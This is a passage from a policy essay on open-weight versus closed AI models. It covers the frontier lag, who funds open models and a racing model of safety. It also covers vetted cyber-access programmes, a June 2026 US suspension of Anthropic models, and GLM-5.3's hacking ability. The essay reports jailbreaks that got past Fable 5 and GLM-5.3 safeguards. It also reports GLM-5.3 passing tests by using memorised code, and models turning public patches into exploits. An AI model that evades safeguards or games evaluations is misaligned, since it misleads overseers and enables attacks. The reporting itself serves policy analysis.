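Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on. According to The Business Times, it usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then not arrive until mid-2027. The Taiwanese report *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) adds that Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, rented more in Europe and considered training on Chinese chips.

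Longer intervals between releases would widen the frontier gap even if each new model were as competitive as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models always come out three months behind the closed frontier. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release, and averages six. With a release every 12 months, the lag grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and models from other companies, would fill some of the time between major releases.

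The rule may also push developers to do more with fewer chips. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of about 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

### Who supplies open-weight models, and who pays?

Most of the leading suppliers are Chinese. Stanford HAI counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models in 2025. Few of these developers can live on what their models earn. Many depend on investors, and others on a parent company that makes its money from something else:

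| Supplier | Open-weight models | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Investors, subscriptions, hosted access |
| Z.ai | GLM | Investors, hosted access |
| DeepSeek | V4, R1 | The hedge fund that founded it, hosted access |
| Amazon | Ergo | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Investors, hosted access, work for companies and governments |
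| Nvidia | Nemotron | Chip sales |
| Meta | Llama | Advertising |

Chinese start-ups publish weights partly to get noticed. According to Interconnects, the best explanation is practical, since the laboratories needed customers, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco area. Uren recounts that Zixuan Li of Z.ai gave a similar reason in November 2025, saying that for the time being the company had to publish its models if it wanted anyone to use them. Publishing also gives researchers credibility among their peers.

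When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can sell the model without having paid to develop it. The American hosting company Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume going through OpenAI's API at the end of March. In 2025 Chinese developers had been moving towards licences that allowed almost any use, but Moonshot chose a more restrictive licence for Kimi K3. Willison points out that a company that sells access to AI models and has revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot can use these agreements to get a share of the hosts' revenue.

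Cloud companies need such terms less. Alibaba can profit when customers run Qwen on its computers, and it also has a stake in the success of Moonshot, a rival it backs financially, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Amazon can also profit when customers run Ergo on its computers. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models.

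Nvidia benefits from almost any open model, because whoever runs one needs chips. In July, it and 24 other companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter urging Congress not to restrict open models too early. Mistral, a French company, has no comparable business to support its models. It published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, and has to make its money from customers who want help running and adapting a European model.

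Suppliers can also change their minds about publishing their best models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, but in July 2026 Meta's best model, Muse Spark 1.1, was closed. Alibaba used to keep its largest models for its cloud customers, but then promised to publish Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights. OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but reserve their most capable systems for services they control, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes.

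The frontier gap therefore depends on business decisions as well as technology. If Moonshot and the other Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their weights, their models would be just as good, but the best new open-weight models would come from companies like Amazon, about three months further behind the frontier. Government pressure could have the same effect. Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in July, but Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting Chinese models that same month.

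### What a smaller lead does to safety

A developer with a long lead has time to stop and test its model, while one with a rival close behind may feel it has to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI then avoids disaster with probability *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

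Suppose everyone knows how capable the teams are and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ. It can then expect almost exactly *s* − Δ, because its safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The rival has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − *e*) × *s* is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader can raise its safety level *s* as high as Δ ÷ *e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

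To put this into months, imagine that making an AI completely safe would take 12 months of extra work. A lead of four months is then worth 4 ÷ 12, or one-third, and a lead of 12 months is worth 1:

| Lead | Enmity (*e*) | Safety work the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 4 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 8 months | 33% |
| 12 months | 1 | 12 months | 0% |
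| 12 months | 0.5 | 12 months | 0% |

With a four-month lead, the leader can spend at most four months on safety when enmity is 1. When enmity is 0.5, it can spend eight months, twice its lead, because its rival also does four months of safety work instead of skipping it to win. Better relations between the teams help as much in this case as doubling the lead.

The percentages depend on highly simplified assumptions. Real companies release many models rather than competing in a single race, and one winner might not take everything. Safety work doesn't always slow a company down, since customers want reliable models. No one knows how to make an AI completely safe with a year's work, either.

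Which rival is closest also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing a new model every 51 days on average, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so each probably worries more about the other than about an open-weight developer several months behind. The frontier gap would matter more if the closed companies agreed to slow down together. Their nearest competitor would then be an open-weight developer outside the agreement, and they could pause for only a few months before it caught up.

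Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A published model reveals a good deal about its developer's capabilities. It probably creates fewer new competitors than one might expect, because downloading Kimi K3 doesn't give anyone the chips to train a better model.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that sharing safety techniques and being open about a project's goals are probably good in both the short and the long run. Sharing source code and scientific discoveries is probably good in the short run, but could tighten the race around the time someone first builds very advanced AI. A developer might then lose if it used any safety method that caused a delay. Bostrom wrote this before open-weight language models were common,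 but publishing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing its code. A company could therefore share its safety research and still keep its best model closed.

### Why a narrow gap might be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out what the winner does with its AI after avoiding a disaster. A company with a 12-month lead might use it to work on safety, but nothing forces it to. It could also use the time to gain so much power that no one could take it back, which is what many supporters of open weights fear most. With a four-month lead, it would face rivals and governments with systems almost as good as its own.

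Interconnects argues that any single company is very likely to have problems controlling such an important technology safely. It also expects strong open models to slow the leaders by forcing closed companies to lower their prices, which leaves less profit to reinvest and makes investors less willing to pay for the next data centre. Ball, who supports open models, has called them "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. So a narrow gap could make the leaders hurry because a rival is close, or slow them down because they have less money. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

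Lambert wants the gap to be narrow but not to disappear. He thinks it is much safer for companies to offer the strongest models through controlled access for several months before similar open-weight ones appear, so that people have time to prepare. He also thinks an open-weight model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks.

A gap of a few months could matter much more if AI begins to do most AI research. A company could then make as much progress in four months as it now makes in several years, so a rival four months behind would be as far behind as one several years behind is today. Rivals would also need enough chips to use their models. A government that downloads a four-month-old model and runs it on a few hundred chips cannot do much to restrain a company that has the newest model and a million chips.

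## What does controlled access achieve, and whom does it leave out?

Controlled access lets chosen people use a powerful model for months before anyone can download one like it. In 2026 Anthropic invited about 200 organisations to use this head start to search for software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. They found flaws much faster than programmers could repair them. Most organisations that could have used the model never got it. In June a single US government order cut off every user of its two successors.

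### How structured access works

Under what Shevlane calls structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and controls how people use the model, either through the model itself or through the procedures around it. For example, a developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical writing from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis tool.

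Procedures matter especially for hacking, because a request often reveals little about the person making it, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them, so the developer needs to know who is asking.

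### How a vetted-access programme works

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes some of Claude's safeguards for people who do security work. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an organisation applies once, and its administrators choose which staff get access. Applicants describe their work, confirm that they have the security controls their tier requires, and provide details that Anthropic can use to verify them. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but only for the tier meant for defence.

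Approval covers only the work the applicant described. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a letter to one successful applicant, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke the permission if it finds the customer doing anything else. The company still blocks some requests from approved customers, such as those for help with stealing data in bulk or running the servers that control hacked computers.

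Anthropic can enforce these terms only if it can see what customers do, so it requires members to let it retain their data, with exemptions for some organisations. This is awkward for a bank or hospital with confidential records. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a newer arrangement in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls.

OpenAI launched a similar programme in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Users who verified more about themselves could get more permissive models. The highest tier offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI warned that it might restrict access for customers who wanted no records kept or who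 used the model through another company's platform, because it could see less of what they did.

OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers. Axios reports in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer safeguards on hacking, while Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can test whether an attack on a flaw would work. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it may ask for more information before or after granting access, and that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

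Anthropic gave its strongest model to a small group it chose. OpenAI accepted many more people, but in April it mostly offered them less restricted versions of models the public already had. OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It still decides who passes its checks, though it aims to use objective criteria and automate more of the process.

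### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, in early April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's hacking ability to its coding skill, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find flaws in it. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic believed AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting these flaws.

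Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview publicly because neither it nor anyone else had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, it offered the model to the members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security.

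Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. By 22 May, far more serious flaws were waiting for attention than anyone had repaired:

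| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The reported flaws include up to 175 that Anthropic passed on without checking, because some projects asked it to. Of the flaws that people checked, 62% were as serious as the model had estimated and 9% were not real. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had gone through similar checks, so that total is less certain.

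The repair figures were low partly because many reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But many open-source projects also depend on volunteers, who were already receiving large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Several told Anthropic that they could not keep up, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic's public tracker showed 1,596 flaws of every severity reported to 281 projects, with 97 repaired.

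Companies can repair their own software faster. In three weeks, businesses patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, a tool that used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. So defenders could still fix many flaws without Mythos Preview, and lack of access to the best model was not always what limited them.

Attackers may not have needed the best model. Resilient Cyber (2026) describes a test in which the security company AISLE checked whether small, cheap open-weight models could detect some of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight models detected the best-known flaw. But AISLE already knew where the flaws were, and finding an unknown flaw in a large program is probably much harder.

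### The preparation window as a sum

The preparation window is the time defenders have between an ability appearing in controlled models and its becoming freely available. It is roughly as long as the lag, which most estimates put at four to seven months. To work out whether defenders can finish in time, subtract the time needed to find flaws, write repairs and get people to install them:

Time to spare = lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

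Take a lag of five months, or about 150 days, which is roughly how long GLM-5.3 took to match one of Mythos Preview's main hacking abilities. Suppose that finding the flaws takes 30 days. Anthropic reports that it took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Researchers then usually wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that people can update their software. If there is no repair, they usually publish after 90 days, so the slower case assumes that the programmers need all of that time:

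| Days | Fast repair | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 150 | 150 |
| Find the flaws | 30 | 30 |
| Write the repairs | 14 | 90 |
| Install them | 45 | 45 |
| Time to spare | 61 | −15 |

In the slow case, anyone can download a capable hacking model about two weeks before the repairs are in place. In practice, repairs would be spread over time, since a team can fix the first flaw while it looks for the next, and some users never update. Attackers need expensive hardware, which would give defenders more time against ordinary criminals than against a government.

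The window also depends on when a defender gets access. On 2 June, about eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic invited some 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. That left them about 94 days of the 150-day window. Even fast repairs, which take 89 days in this example, would have left only five to spare. Defenders who never get access start when the attackers do, unless a public model is good enough or someone else repairs the software they use.

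Cutting the time to write a repair from 90 days to 14 saves 76 days, which is as useful as persuading every open-weight developer to wait two and a half months, and probably easier.

### Why delay can't last

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the preparation window an "adaptation buffer". She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but opposes trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous abilities from spreading.

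Toner's argument depends on the difference between restricting the frontier and restricting a fixed ability. Training the most capable model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies able to do it. But once someone has built a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, the cost of matching that ability falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a model with the same ability may run on a gaming chip. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, until anyone with enough land was under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in its soil.

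Toner would use the delay to teach the operators of essential services about the coming attacks, build new defensive tools with the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Holding back open releases for a while can lengthen the delay. Better forecasting can too, because defenders who know which capability is coming can start preparing before a model has it.

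In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend adaptation alongside controls on AI. They point out that controls block good uses as well as bad ones and become less practical as more developers build advanced systems. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.

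Toner does not promise that this will work. If AI improves very fast, society might face several new threats at once, with too little time to adapt to any of them. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control.

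The preparations also need funding. The Stimson Center criticises the US government for tightening access to AI while proposing to cut $700 million from its main civilian cybersecurity agency for 2027. It accepts that temporary limits may have been right for Mythos, but worries that they take money and attention away from repairs. The two don't have to compete, since Glasswing used restricted access to speed up repairs. But if nobody uses the delay to make repairs, restricting access only postpones the attacks.

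### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic disabled both. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls to stop the company from giving foreigners access.

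Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the US order as unprecedented. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access to Mythos for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

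The government feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards with a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic protested that the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models for such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

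Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could also find them, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. One of the models tested was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the foreigners in question could download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But the government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders could not properly compare the two accounts.

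On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

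Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also stopped harmless programming requests more often, and sent them to the older Opus 4.8. Resilient Cyber reports that many security researchers were frustrated when this happened to their legitimate work. The filter therefore made the public model somewhat less useful to defenders.

OpenAI also limited access that month. At the administration's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) puts the initial number at around 20 companies. The government lifted these limits in early July after CAISI tested the model, according to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI had gone along with the process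 but said in a blog post that it should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

### Depending on a supplier and its government

In June, Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers but could not. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch" and said it showed why Europe needed its own AI.

Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries by June, but Mythos 5 came back first for American organisations only. Vetting made this easier, because a company that knows who its customers are can readmit them selectively. If Anthropic had known every Fable 5 user's nationality, it could perhaps have kept serving Americans, but it could also have excluded foreigners more precisely.

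The standoff also had a political side. The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This doesn't show that the June order was a punishment, but without a published order or an agreed standard for judging a jailbreak, other countries had little to reassure them that it wasn't. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and based on technical evidence.

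Most customers lost only the newest model for 19 days. The suspension would have been much more serious for a hospital that had built its defences around Fable 5 and was under attack at the time. The hospital could have switched to Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, unless a wider order had blocked those too.

### Who gets left out?

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. By then, Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations, or roughly one for every thousand that would need the tools, at best. Many of the first invited were among the world's largest technology companies. Later versions of Mythos have also stayed restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5.1 as available only to a small set of vetted organisations.

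Starting with large suppliers makes some sense. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits, including people in countries with no Glasswing partner. But Mozilla won't repair a booking system that a regional hospital wrote for itself, or the tax software of a small country. The hospital and the country need a tool they can use on their own code, and they are the least likely to get access early.

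Selection also gives the chosen firms an advantage over competitors. A security company with early access can offer its customers a better service than a start-up that has to wait. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* makes the broader objection that the world can't keep relying on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. Independent researchers could also check Anthropic's warnings more easily if they had a comparable model.

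Supporters of controlled access reply that many people can use a model without possessing it. Millions of people used Fable 5 without holding its weights. OpenAI also lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its security models into their products, so a hospital can benefit without passing OpenAI's checks itself. For many small organisations, such a product is more useful than a model they can download, because they have no one to run a large model and may have no one to write the repairs.

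Shevlane also doubts that the people with the least power would gain the most from wide release. Even if everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still be the ones with the authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't start using AI surveillance on the boss, even if the software is free. Controlled access could also protect people with less power, for example if developers denied their models to governments that wanted them for political repression.

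This is a good answer to the claim that everyone needs the weights, but a weaker one for people who are refused access or who lose it because of a decision they had no part in. Shevlane proposes taking some of these decisions away from developers. Governments could set rules for who gets access, much as they stop shops from selling alcohol to children, or an independent organisation could host many companies' models and apply the same standards to all of them. Such an organisation could consider a small hospital's request as seriously as Microsoft's, though if it were based in the United States, an order like the one in June would bind it too.

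## What happened when advanced hacking skill reached open-weight models?

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build working attacks on software by itself. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the same ability. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six successive versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

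Nobody seems to have publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 so far. This is good evidence that the release didn't cause an immediate catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about ordinary crime and spying, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker ran in private.

### Z.ai's delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would spend two weeks testing it and strengthening its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it.

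Z.ai described the hacking ability as "emergent". According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the ability developed faster than the company expected as it increased late-stage training. But Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise security tasks, so the company must have expected some improvement. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a developer can greatly improve a model's hacking ability without training a new model from scratch.

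Much of the testing came before the announcement. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of these were of medium to high severity, but Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical, so it is unclear how many were severe.

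Z.ai also added safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once its weights were public.

The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, so the delay lasted 11 days. Anthropic's partners had needed slightly longer, two weeks on average, to repair a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Z.ai's partners had more time if they reported flaws during the earlier tests, but for everyone else the delay served mostly as a warning.

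### Size and licence

Published descriptions of GLM-5.3 disagree because Z.ai released two models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a model with 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. That matches the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The larger GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to its model card, and the Italian IT company noze found that it comes with a separate licence (*GLM-5.3*).

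The GLM-5.3 licence is close to the MIT licence but adds one condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over 12 months, the company must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) also lists this condition and notes that courts have not tested many of the custom licences on open-weight models.

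The review would apply to the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and can watch for abuse. It would not cover small hosts that don't vet their customers, or gangs with their own chips.

By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and Flash about 441,000 times. These figures suggest that many people preferred the model that was easier to run, though they don't show how many were using either one. Others had already made compressed versions of GLM-5.3 that need less memory. The assessments below are of the full-size model, and Flash may be less capable.

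### How good is GLM-5.3 at hacking?

Z.ai published its own scores in August. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, followed on 17 September and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic on 29 September. At the end of October, Japan's AI Safety Institute and the security firm Irregular published their results, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The main results are:

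| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym: 1,507 tasks on known flaws | 84.5% | Fable 5 83.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6% |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym: 869 tasks on building attacks, longer time limit | 130 solved | Fable 5 247, GPT-5.6 Sol 293 |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench: attacks on 41 known browser flaws | 54% | Fable 5 78%, GPT-5.6 Sol 77% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three tries | About 61% | Leading US models about four months ahead overall |
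| Anthropic | Working browser attacks in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview 56 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one try | 52% | Opus 4.8 33%, GLM-5.2 21% |
| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra 9 of 10 on a similar test |

Z.ai's best result, GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym, is also its least informative about real attacks, because the test uses known flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), written before the weights came out, points to the paper that introduced CyberGym. In that paper, models crashed programs 759 times, but manual checks confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

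The scores for building attacks are more relevant, and on these GLM-5.3 is well behind the leading American models in Z.ai's own table. Z.ai did not itself run Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap.

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag is shorter than the six to seven months Barry found using Epoch AI's index, but the testers' results on ExploitBench are fairly close. CAISI counted the best of three tries, while the Japanese institute allowed one, which would partly explain CAISI's higher score. A Chinese company might want to exaggerate its model's ability, and a US agency has different interests, so their similar results are more convincing than either would be alone.

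Anthropic's result looks the most alarming, because GLM-5.3 almost equalled Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Mythos Preview had six more successes, but this does not show that it was better. If the attempts were independent, a gap of about ten would be normal between two equally good models. By September, however, Mythos Preview was nearly six months old, and Anthropic had stronger models.

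Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people seeing open-weight models as dangerous, because it sells access to closed models and loses business when customers switch to free ones. Lawfare cites a source, described by Axios as close to the Trump administration, who says that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check its conclusions against other tests. The tests by CAISI and the Japanese institute support its conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks.

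### Refusals and failed tests

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular didn't need them, because GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack scenarios.

These results reflect poorly on Z.ai's extra safety work, although better refusals would have done little to stop a skilled attacker, as was also true for GLM-5.2.

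The Japanese test shows how easily an evaluator can miss a dangerous ability. On its first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute checked the records and found that the model had submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings that controlled how the model received its own earlier reasoning, its score rose to 8.34. They changed all three at once, so they could not tell which mattered most.

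With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the most dangerous stage on eight flaws, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none and Opus 4.8 on one. All 41 tasks together cost about $679. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, the institute had described the spread of advanced attack-building to open-weight models as limited, but its new results overturned that conclusion within a month.

The tests can also overstate GLM-5.3's ability. The Japanese institute and the other ExploitBench testers used one part of a browser in isolation, without the protections that surround it on a real computer. The model may also have seen the flaws or their repairs in its training data. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find. The model had used code it remembered in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its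 way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Sometimes the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found, and closed models also use remembered code. But a model that recognises the original code can spot a planted change without being equally good at finding a new flaw.

### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on software that people were using. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, it puts the repair in the browser's public code before it sends the update to users. For a while, anyone can read the repair, but most users don't have it yet. Security researchers call this period the "patch gap".

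*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to attack people who had not yet received them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything that was public by that version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then let it work without further help. Mozilla had described the fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model worked out which ones mattered for security.

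It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it made a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. Firefox has about 200 million users.

Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Epoch AI puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per version, so an attacker could have had a working attack on every version in that period for about $6,000, or around $150 a day. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000. This suggests Chrome was much harder to attack, though a better model might still succeed.

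In every attack, the model used both published repairs and a flaw that nobody had made public, which it found again each time. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

### What the experiment means for repair times

The Firefox experiment shows that the usual 45-day wait before researchers publish a flaw's details gives less protection when the software is open source, because a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

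The number of days a user is exposed to such an attack is roughly:

Days exposed = (days from public repair to user's update) − (days to build an attack)

Suppose a repair is public for ten days before Mozilla ships it, and a user installs the update five days later. The user is exposed for one day if attackers need two weeks to build an attack from the repair, and for 13 days if they need only two days. To avoid exposure in the second case, the user would have to install the update within two days of the repair becoming public, or within 12 hours in the fastest case Epoch AI observed.

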